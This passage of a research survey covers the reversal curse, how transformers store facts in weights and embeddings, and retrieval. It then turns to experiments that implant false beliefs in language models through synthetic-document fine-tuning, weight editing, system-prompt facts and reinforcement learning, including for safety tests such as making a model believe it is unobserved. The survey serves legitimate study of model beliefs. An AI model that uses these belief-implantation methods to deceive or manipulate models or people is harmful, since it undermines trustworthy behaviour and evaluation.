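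Wang and Sun used a weight decay of 0.25, which may be one reason for their 0.0%, though a setting that is weak in one experiment may not be weak in another. The family data also make the task easier, which Kim and colleagues don't discuss in connection with reversal. Everyone in a family has the same middle and last names, so a question about Emily Scott Wall's father already contains most of his name, and the model only has to choose among a few relatives. But guessing among three possible fathers would be right only a third of the time, so near-perfect accuracy requires the model to use the trained link between parent and child in reverse.

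### Training a model to predict the hidden name

Another remedy changes the training objective so that the model has to predict the first-named entity from the second. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared two such methods with standard next-token training. In masked language modelling, the model predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides of them, as masked diffusion models do. The other method trains an ordinary left-to-right model on examples that contain a copy of the fact with some words hidden, followed by the complete fact, which the model has to predict. If the copy hides "Daphne Barrington" but includes the title of her work, the model must predict her name with the title already in its context.

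Their simplest dataset has 1,000 entities, 20 relations and 20 opposite relations. Each fact is three tokens long: an entity, a relation and another entity. The researchers trained small models from scratch on all 40,000 possible statements except 200 reversed ones. They also fine-tuned pretrained models on facts written in English, including Berglund and colleagues' celebrity facts and comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Models trained with standard next-token prediction scored near 0% on reverse queries. The table shows how the other two methods did.

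| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right with hidden words | Either method, first entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The columns for the English facts don't compare the methods fairly, because the masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the left-to-right model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The last column is more informative. When the copy left the first entity visible, a left-to-right model still had to write it, but could reproduce it from the context. The model never had to work out the entity from the other end of the fact, and it didn't learn to do so.

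In a further test on the masked model, the researchers hid the first entity and the relation but never the second entity, so the model used the second entity to predict the others but never had to predict it. The model still scored 0% on the forward query. Coda-Forno and colleagues call this a prediction bias, meaning that the model doesn't learn to produce a token it has only seen as input. They note that developers often train assistants on the loss for the answer alone, which may have a similar effect on facts that appear only in the question.

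The successful models had learned to retrieve the first entity only when the relation called for it, not just that the two entities go together. The researchers tested this with prompts such as "glon are more dangerous than". A model that had learned only the association would falsely complete this with "femp", but the successful models never did.

### One record or two?

These models could answer both forward and reverse queries, so Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether both answers came from a single stored representation. They recorded the MLP activations just before the model gave the missing entity, once for the forward query and once for the reverse, and averaged the cosine distance between the two over 20 facts. The forward and reverse activations for a fact were far apart, and in the masked model they were about as far apart as those for unrelated facts.

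Two records that are far apart can still be connected in a regular way, such as by a fixed shift that turns any fact into its reverse. To look for such a connection, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the vector for a reversed fact from the vector for the original, and did the same for pairs of different facts. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. In the left-to-right model, the classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from a fact and an unrelated one. In the masked model, it confused reversals mainly with facts about the same source entity. They conclude that the results of both methods are consistent with two separate entries for each fact.

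The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because the sample had only twenty facts and the classifier could detect only linear connections. The two tests also give conflicting results, since the distances suggest that the left-to-right model groups facts by subject and the classifier suggests that the masked model does. A more basic problem is that the activations were measured just before the answer, when the forward query is about to produce "B" and the reverse query is about to produce "A". The activations might differ there because the answers differ, even if both queries drew on the same record. (This objection is not in the paper.) It might be better to measure wherever the model first combines the entity in the question with the relation.

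The 0% scores don't prove separate storage either. They show that training has to reward both predictions, which would be true if the model stored the fact as two entries, but also if it stored a single record that forms only when both predictions are trained. A model that learns one direction of a fact and then answers questions in the other would be stronger evidence for a single record. Wang and Sun's single-embedding models did this, as did some of Kim and colleagues' models.

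In the three-token data, each entity also has a single token, and next-token training included 19,800 reversed facts from which a model could learn that the relations are opposites. By Wang and Sun's reasoning, the model should have succeeded, but it scored near 0%. Wang and Sun used more entities, six pairs of relations instead of twenty, and no position encoding, while the three-token data added random tokens around each fact. Neither study isolates which difference matters, but together they show that giving each entity its own embedding is not enough.

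### Facts held in the embeddings

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) question a different part of the lookup account, the idea that MLP layers hold the facts. They argue that a transformer can store facts in its embeddings and use an MLP layer only to select which one to pass on.

For example, in a model with two relations, "mother" and "employer", Tom's embedding could have one block of numbers that encodes his mother and another that encodes his employer. When the prompt is "Tom, employer", the MLP layer lets the employer block through and suppresses the other. A single unit can do this for one number x by computing max(0, x + g − 1), where g is 1 if the prompt asks for the relation stored in x's block and 0 if it doesn't. If x is 0 or 1, the unit outputs x for the right relation and 0 for the wrong one. This calculation is the same for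 every person.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store any set of one-to-one facts about N subjects and R relations in this way, with embeddings of length 6R log N + 1. Doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed amount to that length. Each new subject still needs its own embedding, so the facts take up space in the embedding table rather than in the MLP layer.

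They then trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 entities to see whether ordinary training would find this solution. When the model could adjust its embeddings, it learned up to sixteen relations perfectly with embeddings of length 128. When the embeddings stayed at their random starting values, as the usual lookup theories assume, it needed a length of 512 for sixteen relations. A linear map for each relation could read the right attribute from the trained embeddings but did no better than chance on the random ones.

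The researchers also replaced every fact in a trained model. They froze the network, made up random new facts about the same entities, and calculated subject embeddings that would encode the new facts in the format the model already used. The frozen MLP layer retrieved a substantial share of the new facts without further training. A layer that stored the original facts as keys and values should have failed. In the control model with random embeddings, the same procedure scored near chance.

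Models whose embeddings were too small made errors that fit this account. With embeddings of length 48 for sixteen relations, a model answered 59% of queries correctly, and in 84% of its errors it gave another attribute of the same subject. A random wrong answer would do so 0.4% of the time. In those errors, the model had found the right subject but not selected the right block.

Whether large models work this way is less certain. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five pretrained models and could predict an attribute's output embedding from the subject's internal vector. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.44 for films and 0.69 for people. The best layers were 50–80% of the way through the network, so the attributes were not simply stored in the input embeddings. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that models add information about a subject layer by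 layer. But the probe results are correlational, and the layers that add the information could still be using lookups.

### Does moving the facts remove the one-way access?

Ravfogel and colleagues' main experiments use forward queries, so this account of reverse queries is an inference from their model's design. Training on "Tom's employer is Mary" changes Tom's input embedding and Mary's output embedding, which the model uses to score her as an answer. These models keep input and output embeddings in separate tables, so the training doesn't change Mary's input embedding, which the model reads first in a reverse query. That embedding would have an "employee" block only if the training data had included queries about her employees. The model still looks up the fact only by its subject, but in the embedding table rather than the MLP layer.

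The reverse information is in the table, however, since Tom is the person whose employer block encodes Mary. Someone could find him by comparing Mary's code with that block in every row. A transformer compares a vector with every row of a table at its last step, when it scores all possible next tokens. If one table served for both input and output, as in many models, that step could in principle find Tom. Tom's embedding would match best if the earlier layers put Mary's code in the employer position of the vector.

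This possibility is speculative, but it would help explain Wang and Sun's results. Their models could reverse facts when each entity had its own embedding, but not when names had two tokens and no row of the output table stood for a whole person. The possibility wouldn't explain the failure on the three-token facts, unless those models used two tables or never learned to put the code in the right position.

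A more general version of this idea appears in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. Its authors' example is a model that learns which countries border each other. A lookup table would list each country beside its neighbours. A geometric memory is more like an atlas, in which each country has a location and neighbours lie close together. In symbols, if Φ(u) is the embedding of item u, the score for v after u is

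- Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v) in a lookup, where the embeddings are arbitrary and the matrix W stores the pairs
- Φ(u)·Φ(v) in the simplest geometric memory, where the embeddings themselves store the pairs

Because Φ(u)·Φ(v) equals Φ(v)·Φ(u), a model that stored facts in exactly this form would answer forward and reverse queries equally well. The paper doesn't test this on reverse queries like "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" Such a model would also be unable to tell "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice" without something extra to represent the relation.

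The paper's main experiment used a network of items shaped like a star, with thousands of separate paths leading out from a centre. A transformer learned every link between neighbours, and some complete paths. It was then given only the last item of a path it had never seen whole, and had to name the path's first item after the centre. Models named the right item on networks of tens of thousands of items, in some cases with 100% accuracy. If they had looked up each link in turn, they would have had to work back through five to ten links in one pass, which should be very hard to learn from training that rewards only the final answer. The embeddings of each path's first and last items were close together, so the answer was effectively one step away. A model whose embeddings stayed at random values failed even after 50,000 passes through the data.

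The "unclear why" in the paper's title refers to training settling on this geometry even though the model had room for a lookup and a lookup was no harder to find. On a tiny network, a model with fixed embeddings could memorise the links as a lookup in two training steps, while a geometry took about a hundred. The geometry also wasn't much more compact than a lookup for networks of this shape.

On the reversal question, training on links in one direction was enough for a geometry to form on small networks but not for path-finding on large ones. A model that learned only the links leading away from the centre of a large network did badly at writing paths in either direction. The paper suggests that missing reverse links either damage the geometry or prevent the model from retrieving what the geometry contains. These explanations correspond to restricted and unreachable storage, and telling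 them apart would require inspecting the embeddings of the large models that failed. Geometric storage therefore weakens the one-way account without refuting it. One-way training can produce embeddings that reflect a connection in both directions, but on large networks a model still needed to see both directions to use it.

The same experiments may explain why the identity bridge helps. In the small networks, adding links from each item to itself made the geometry smoother, because without them the model also learned directions that placed neighbours far apart. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* connects this to earlier results on two-step reasoning. The same explanation might also apply to the reversal results of Ma and colleagues.

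These models can even do better with stored facts than with facts in the prompt. An earlier version of the path task put a new network in the prompt each time, and left-to-right models failed on networks with a handful of paths. Wang and Sun report a similar result for arithmetic. They taught their repaired model statements such as "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", then asked for values that required three deductions from up to about 6,500 facts. The model needed reversal to store each result under the right variable. It outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two reasoning models from 2025 that had all the facts in their prompts, and its accuracy fell less as the problems grew. The comparison is uneven because the small model had trained on problems of exactly this kind, but it means that context does not always have the advantage over weights. Reading thousands of facts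 from a prompt has its own difficulties, and a model that has organised its facts during training can avoid some of them.

### Bringing the training text back into the context

Another approach is to keep the training text and return it to the prompt when a question needs it, without changing how the weights store facts. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke et al., 2025) tested this on the same three-token reversal facts and on three other tasks. The term comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered through a maze, ignoring the food and water, but went straight to what they needed when they later became hungry or thirsty. *Latent learning* proposes that models trained by gradient updates mostly lack this ability, because the weights keep information in a form suited to the training task.

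The problem also appeared in a task that did not involve reversal. The model learned thousands of codes, each of which replaced 40 input symbols with others. It saw the full definition of every code and practised encoding messages, but for some codes a few symbols never appeared in the practice messages. Afterwards it could encode messages with new combinations of the practised symbols. It could also use the unpractised symbols when the definition was in its prompt. Without the definition there, it almost always got them wrong, even though it could recite the definition from memory. The pattern was the same for reversal. The model recalled forward facts and could reverse facts given in its prompt, but it scored close to zero on reversals left out of training.

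The researchers then gave the model an "oracle", a stand-in for a perfect search system, which placed at least one relevant training document in the context during both training and testing. In most tasks it also added several irrelevant documents. The model now did very well on the held-out reversals and the unpractised symbols. Neither irrelevant documents alone nor larger training batches produced a substantial improvement.

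Retrieval alone wasn't enough. Of the reversal documents, 12.5% contained both a fact and its reverse, so the model could practise reversing a statement in its context. Without those documents, a model with the oracle got only about 12% of the held-out reversals right. Without similar practice on the codes, it got about 6% right.

Retrieval helped less on more complex tasks. On encyclopedia-like articles, it helped only modestly, probably because the articles included few examples of reasoning within a document. When entities of the same kind had many properties in common, the model without retrieval also did fairly well on reversals, because it could find the answer by association. In a maze with twenty objects, agents had to reach five that had never been their goal in that maze, though they had often passed them. Retrieved episodes helped, but the agents still succeeded much less often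 than they did with familiar goals.

These results don't show how the weights store a fact, because the retrieved document supplies the answer. The failures without the document fit restricted storage, but they also fit unreachable storage, because the researchers didn't look for a change to the prompt or the activations that would bring out the reverse answer.

The results also show a limitation of using the weights as a model's only memory. Whoever trains the model has to guess which questions it will need to answer later and add training data for them, such as reversed copies of the facts. With a stored document, nobody has to guess in advance, because the model can use the document when the question arrives. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to complementary learning systems, a neuroscience theory in which the hippocampus quickly records particular episodes while the cortex slowly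 learns general patterns. They expect AI systems to need both extra training data and retrieval, since even people often fail to recall the right episode.

The oracle always found the right document, but a real system would have to search for it. For reversal, that search should be fairly easy, though this is an inference that the experiments did not test. An ordinary text index lists a document under every word it contains, so "Plato taught Aristotle" is as easy to find from "Aristotle" as from "Plato". Questions that combine several facts are harder, because some of the documents needed may not contain the words in the question.

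## Experiments on whether models treat stored and prompted facts as true

A model can draw the right conclusions from a statement without treating it as true, just as someone who knows that cakes bake at about 350°F can work out what would happen to a bakery's energy bill if the right temperature were 450°F. Most of the experiments described so far tested inference, often with invented facts, such as those about Daphne Barrington, that didn't conflict with anything the model had learned. To test whether a model treats a fact as true, researchers use facts that conflict with what it learned in pretraining, because its answers then show which version it relies on.

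Some of this work is for safety research. Researchers who want to know how a model would behave if it held a certain false belief, for example that nobody is testing it, first have to make the model hold that belief.

### Belief depth

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) introduced belief depth, a measure of how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. It has three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, even when nobody mentions it. Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or someone argues against the fact. The third part is whether the model's internal vectors for the fact resemble its vectors for true statements.

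The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts were of four kinds:

| Kind of fact | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Recent event in the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | News reports, but not general knowledge |
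| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each fact they prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. They then compared three ways of implanting it:

- Prompting: Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (text that a model reads before the conversation starts), each as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
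- Direct editing: They broke the description into single-sentence claims and wrote these into the weights with AlphaEdit.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning: A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that assume the fact is true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

To test generality with the cake fact, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. They had another model judge whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and discarded the ambiguous responses.

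Prompting and training on synthetic documents both did well on these tests, except with egregiously false facts, while direct editing mostly failed. One false fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices set by Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked for advice on a finance curriculum, the prompted model and the document-trained model both recommended psychology courses and cited the invented research. The edited model listed arguments for and against without using the false fact. AlphaEdit, the editing method, writes one subject–object link at a time, which doesn't suit a claim made up of many connected statements.

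When the researchers challenged the models, the prompted ones often gave up the false fact, while the document-trained ones mostly kept to it. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false in fine-tuning and should answer from common sense. In others, they asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the false fact, or had another model argue against it for four turns. Some document-trained models tried to persuade their opponent with details from the invented world.

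Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and told it to look for contradictions in its knowledge. They tried four ways of making it reason for longer, and none consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. The model changed sides partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one response it wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on the implanted 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may not encourage models to question their own facts, so the result may partly reflect how the model reasons rather than the strength of the belief.

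### Which facts resist

Blatantly false claims were the hardest to implant. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated it. A fact stored in the weights can therefore determine the answer to one kind of question but not another. Similarly, Jang and colleagues' list prompt failed to retrieve capitals that an ordinary sentence retrieved.

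The probability that the unmodified model gave to the false answer predicted how well synthetic documents would work, explaining about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. The model usually came to believe more plausible facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. Belief in egregious facts kept rising with more documents, but this required different documents rather than repeated ones. Training on 2,000 documents repeated many times, instead of 40,000 different ones, lowered belief in one egregious fact from 80% to 50%.

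Results for events after the training data ends are weaker evidence that the method works, because the unmodified model already treated many of the false versions as plausible. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was often that nothing had happened.

A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description, instead of the varied documents, answered direct questions about the fact just as well but used the fact much less in related tasks. Berglund and colleagues also trained on paraphrases, so narrow training text may partly explain why their models could use learned facts only in limited ways. It can't explain the zero scores on reverse queries, though, because answering those requires only the information in the original sentence.

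### What happens to a warning in the training text

Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every training document, explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When they showed a model such a document and asked whether to trust it, the model easily recognised that it was false. Training on the same documents still implanted the false facts. The warning weakened belief in egregious facts and had little or no effect on the others, even when it listed the specific claims that were false.

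This is another context–weights gap. A model with the document in its prompt can connect the warning to the claims below it, but a model trained on the document gives the claims without the warning. The one-way account could explain this, although the researchers didn't test it. On that account, training strengthens a link from "cake" to "450°F", and nothing in a later question about cakes leads back to the warning.

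Implanting did fail when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that system prompt, the trained model did not give the false facts. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document was less effective at preventing implanting. Slocum and colleagues think the training on conversations changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. This explanation fits the result but is speculative.

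### When the false fact is only in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues' prompts were the best of 20 attempts at persuasion. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a simpler set-up in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They put one false statement in Qwen3-8B's system prompt, inside a tag labelled "facts", and then asked the model questions. They say the model "believes" the statement if it behaves as if the statement were true. Their belief rate counts only responses that follow the false fact and never name the prompt as the source, in either the answer or the written reasoning.

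The unmodified model's belief rate was 0.09 on simple questions about the fact. In a separate test with 80 facts, the model didn't follow the false fact in 70% of responses. It followed the fact but attributed it to the prompt in 22%, and followed it without citing the prompt in only 8%.

A model that fails by answering with the true fact is relying on its own knowledge, but one that fails by citing the prompt may or may not accept the statement. Someone who says "according to the memo, the meeting is at three" may believe the memo. The model's citation is also accurate, because the fact did come from the prompt. The belief rate therefore measures whether the model presents a fact as its own knowledge, which is a stricter test than whether it accepts the fact.

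In a further test, the user asked whether the false statement was accurate and then claimed twice that reliable sources contradicted it. The unmodified model affirmed the statement at the start and still held to it at the end in 0.6% of conversations. Conversations in which the model rejected the statement in its first reply also count as failures, so this figure doesn't measure how easily the model gives up a statement it has accepted.

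Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about many other false facts, each with its fact in the tag. On facts it had not seen in training, the belief rate rose to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. A model trained this way held to the false fact in 47% of the conversations with objections. In one example, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user asked how old the company was, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this founding date, and answered 28. Another model with the same statement in its prompt attributed Apple's history in Cupertino to a rebranding in 2006.

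So models don't have to treat a fact in context as someone else's claim. That is how this model handled such facts before special training, and training could change it. The change was less complete in other tests:

- The training and test facts came from the same generator. On false facts from two public datasets, the belief rate was only about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000.
- A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, learned to follow the false fact in about 90% of responses, but in at most 20% did it do so without citing the prompt.
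- At least one test question told the model to answer "based on this account". Following the fact there shows that the model understood the request, not that it took the fact to be true.

A later stage of training raised the belief rate further, and the share of conversations in which the model withstood the objections rose to 55%. But that stage used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following the false fact without mentioning the prompt, which is almost exactly what the belief rate measures. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model may have learned to stop citing its source without changing what it takes to be true.

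They also found that storing a false fact in the weights can have wider effects. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the "Ondari River". The unmodified model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8% of being real. The average was 34.3% across 25 models, each trained on synthetic documents about one false fact, and 11.6% for the model trained to accept facts from the tag. Confidence in real things hardly changed. Training on documents that confidently describe a nonexistent thing apparently makes a model more willing to accept other unfamiliar names as real, so it does more than change one entry in a lookup table.

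### Reading truth from the inside

A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors for statements known to be true or false, then applied to other statements. Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. Except for the most egregious facts, the probes mostly classified the false version as true and the original version as false, both after synthetic document fine-tuning and after prompting. Prompting worked about as well as fine-tuning on this test, but prompted models abandoned the facts much more readily.

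In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell them apart, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false facts. They missed only facts implanted with synthetic documents: all of those about events after the training data ends, and three of the five about recent events before that. However, a probe can identify a fact as false without the model disbelieving it. One probe responded partly to features associated with hypothetical situations and with how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than web pages do.

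Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which converts a middle-layer vector into the words it makes more likely in the output. At each layer, they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". Just after the tag, before any question, unmodified Qwen3-8B averaged 0.53 such words per layer when the fact was false and 0.007 when it was true. In the model trained to accept tagged facts, both figures were about 0.01.

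The two methods disagree about how unmodified models treat a false fact in the prompt. The probe suggests the model represents the fact as true, while the lens suggests it registers the fact as false. Differences in the prompts may explain part of this, since one study chose the most persuasive of 20 prompts and the other used a bare statement. The models also differed greatly in size.

The probe may also measure something other than belief. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that the truth directions in a model's vectors are sensitive to context, so a probe's prediction for a sentence can depend on related sentences before it. A probe might then classify a false statement as true because it agrees with the prompt. Models can also represent a claim separately from what is real. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation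 lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models a text in which Anna believes that a cup is blue but it is really red. Capable models answered "blue" for Anna's belief and "red" for the cup's actual color, and the paper traces this to two separable mechanisms.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) looked for belief-like vectors in single attention heads and in the residual stream. They applied four criteria from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024): accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. In large models, the probes distinguished true statements from false ones well, and shifting the vectors along a probe's direction reliably changed the model's behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subject areas. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging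 for single heads.

The effect of shifting the vectors shows that the model uses something along that direction. This is stronger evidence than a probe that only predicts truth, but it doesn't show where the model got the fact. Attention heads handle stored and prompted facts alike, so a head could in principle signal "true" for either.

### Stored facts that give way

Synthetic documents can make a model defend a false fact, but models sometimes abandon true facts that they seem to know well. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took just under a thousand questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading text to the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after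 reading that six other AI agents had given that answer.

The researchers suspected that a fact is more stable when the model also knows the facts around it. For each target fact they wrote about eight neighbouring questions, for example about the person's career, and computed a score:

score = p(target) × [p(neighbour 1) × … × p(neighbour m)]^(1/m)

Here p is the share of the model's attempts at the question that were correct, and m is the number of neighbours. The experiment then compared the 35% of facts with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest, using only facts that the model had always answered correctly on its own. The table shows how far accuracy fell, relative to its starting level, when the prompt included one misleading message from another agent.

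| Model | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

In all four models, the fall was smaller for facts with well-known neighbours. Asking the model to reconsider its answer usually reduced the fall, from 28.8% to 16.0% for Qwen3-30B's lowest-scoring facts. Asking it to reason before answering sometimes made the fall larger.

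A training experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it hadn't known. After training on paraphrased questions and answers, it got 92.4% right in plain questioning but only 30.9% under misleading text. When they then trained it to give the same answers whatever related or irrelevant text came first, it got 93.0% and 60.6%. So two training methods can give similar accuracy on direct questions but differ greatly in how robust the learned facts are, as Slocum and colleagues found when they compared paraphrases with varied documents.

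These tests can't distinguish a change of belief from a willingness to go along with others. A model that repeats "Jacob Palis" may be acting like people in conformity experiments, who sometimes give an answer they privately think is wrong. A single agent that gave the correct answer greatly reduced the effect, as it does with people.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

If a model believes something, the belief should show up in more than one kind of answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this with cases where the truth is uncertain. The model judged from clinical data whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, and from the record of a game of Werewolf whether a certain player was the werewolf. It also predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

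There were 500 cases per domain, and each came with 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked the model to choose from a scale, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a decision they used the formula

log-odds of "yes" = α + β log(z / (1 − z))

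where α and β are fixed for each prompt and β is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. For the numerical answer, they assumed that the stated probability scatters around z.

After fitting the formula on one set of cases, they estimated z for new cases from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Using two numbers for z did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking such a model for a probability is a good way to measure z.

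They also checked whether equivalent instructions led to equivalent decisions. In different prompts, they told the model to say yes if the probability was above one third, told it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that won two points or lost one. All three imply the same threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to it under every wording. Weaker models often needed more confidence to place the bet.

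These beliefs are about cases described in the prompt, so they aren't stored facts. The weights supply general knowledge, such as which signs point to kidney disease, but the patient's data are in context. The model's reasoning also becomes part of the context and affects the result. When Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model had written.

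A model can therefore act consistently on information in its prompt, but it could do so either because it believes the information or because it is assuming it for the task. Slocum and colleagues' prompted models also used a false fact consistently in related tasks, and then often abandoned it when challenged. Smolin and Wilder's cases gave the models no reason to doubt the descriptions, so their experiment is more like the test of generality than the test of robustness.

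### Beside the reversal results

The reversal experiments favored facts in context, but the belief experiments often favored facts in the weights. After training on enough varied documents, a model asserted a false fact as its own knowledge and defended it, while the unmodified Qwen3-8B usually rejected a false fact in its prompt or attributed it to the prompt. This evidence suggests that models can infer more from facts in context but tend to treat them as someone's claims. They can assert and defend stored facts, but recall them from fewer directions.

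The contrast is only suggestive, because the two sets of experiments used different facts, models and tests. Berglund and colleagues' facts about celebrities contradicted nothing the models had learned, so the models had no competing answer. A model might still not treat such a fact as its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger's trained models cited the prompt more often for events after their training data ended, which they also had no earlier knowledge of.

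The training texts also differed. Berglund and colleagues' sentences stated each fact in one order, while Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents varied freely and probably stated many facts in both. If a model trained on those documents could answer reverse queries, it might simply have learned each direction separately.

A single experiment could test both properties on the same facts. Researchers could generate thousands of varied documents about Daphne Barrington that always put her name before the title of her work, fine-tune one copy of a model on them, and give another copy the same facts in its prompt. They could then ask both copies the reverse question, "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?", and test how each responds to an opponent who denies that she directed it. If the first copy kept asserting the fact but couldn't answer the reverse question, and the second answered the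 question but stopped asserting the fact, the contrast would no longer depend on comparing different studies.

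## Philosophical arguments over whether stored facts are beliefs

A model that asserts a false claim and defends it against objections behaves in some respects like a believer. But philosophers usually also expect believers to be able to draw conclusions from a belief, together with their other beliefs. A model that has learned "A is B" but can't name A when asked what B is seems to fail to draw even the easiest conclusion.

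### The argument from inferential isolation

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), the philosopher Stephen Stich distinguished beliefs from other information held in the mind, such as the grammatical rules that, according to linguists, guide ordinary speech. He called these other states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. Suppose a speaker's language system contains a certain rule, and she also believes that if this rule holds, Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule has no connection to her reasoning. She would have concluded it if she had read about the rule in a textbook and believed it. For Stich, almost any belief can combine with others to produce new beliefs, whereas a subdoxastic state is inferentially isolated and serves only a few processes. He added that people can normally become aware of their beliefs,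 but not of their subdoxastic states.

Gareth Evans used a rat to make a similar point in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). A rat may learn to avoid a certain food, but its state produces only avoidance. A person who believes the food is poisonous can throw it away, warn a neighbour or serve it to an enemy, depending on what else they believe and want. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans added the generality constraint, a condition on having thoughts at all. Anyone who can think that Ann is tall and that Bob is rich must also be able to think that Ann is rich.

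Suppose a model has learned through fine-tuning that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". To name the work's director, it needs only that fact and the meaning of "director". The model makes this inference when the sentence is in its prompt, but not from the stored fact. The stored fact then seems as isolated from the model's reasoning as the grammatical rule is from the speaker's. If isolation disqualifies the rule as a belief, it should disqualify the fact too.

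This argument starts from a measured difference between two conditions in the same model. Unlike most objections to machine belief, it doesn't require a view about consciousness or about whether text alone can give words their meaning.

Evans's generality constraint gives the objection only limited support, because the constraint concerns which thoughts a thinker can have, and a model can read the false sentence "Uriah Hawthorne directed 'A Journey Through Time'" and answer questions about it. The objection therefore depends on Stich's distinction and the rat example.

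Neither comparison fits a stored fact exactly. The model can state who Daphne Barrington is when someone asks, whereas no speaker can state an unconscious rule of grammar. The rat's state has a narrow range of both triggers and effects. A stored fact also has a narrow range of triggers, but once something triggers it, the model can use it for many purposes. For example, models that had learned a false baking temperature relied on it in a bakery's budget.

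Written reasoning weakens the objection further. Stich's distinction doesn't require a believer to draw conclusions instantly, and people often work things out on paper. When a model trained to reason in writing combines two stored facts almost as well as two facts in its prompt, it is hard to call the stored facts isolated. Strict reversals remain the difficult case, since the model has to guess names and check them. Yet each check uses a stored fact as a premise, because the model rules out a person whose stored description doesn't match. The model can reason from the fact once it has the name, but it has no direct way to get from the description to the name.

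The argument also applies better to some facts than to others. GPT-5 recalled well-documented facts only somewhat less often on reverse queries than on forward ones. Concluding from the Daphne Barrington example that models have no beliefs in their weights means generalising from facts that a model saw in a few dozen sentences, all in the same order.

### One-way recall in people

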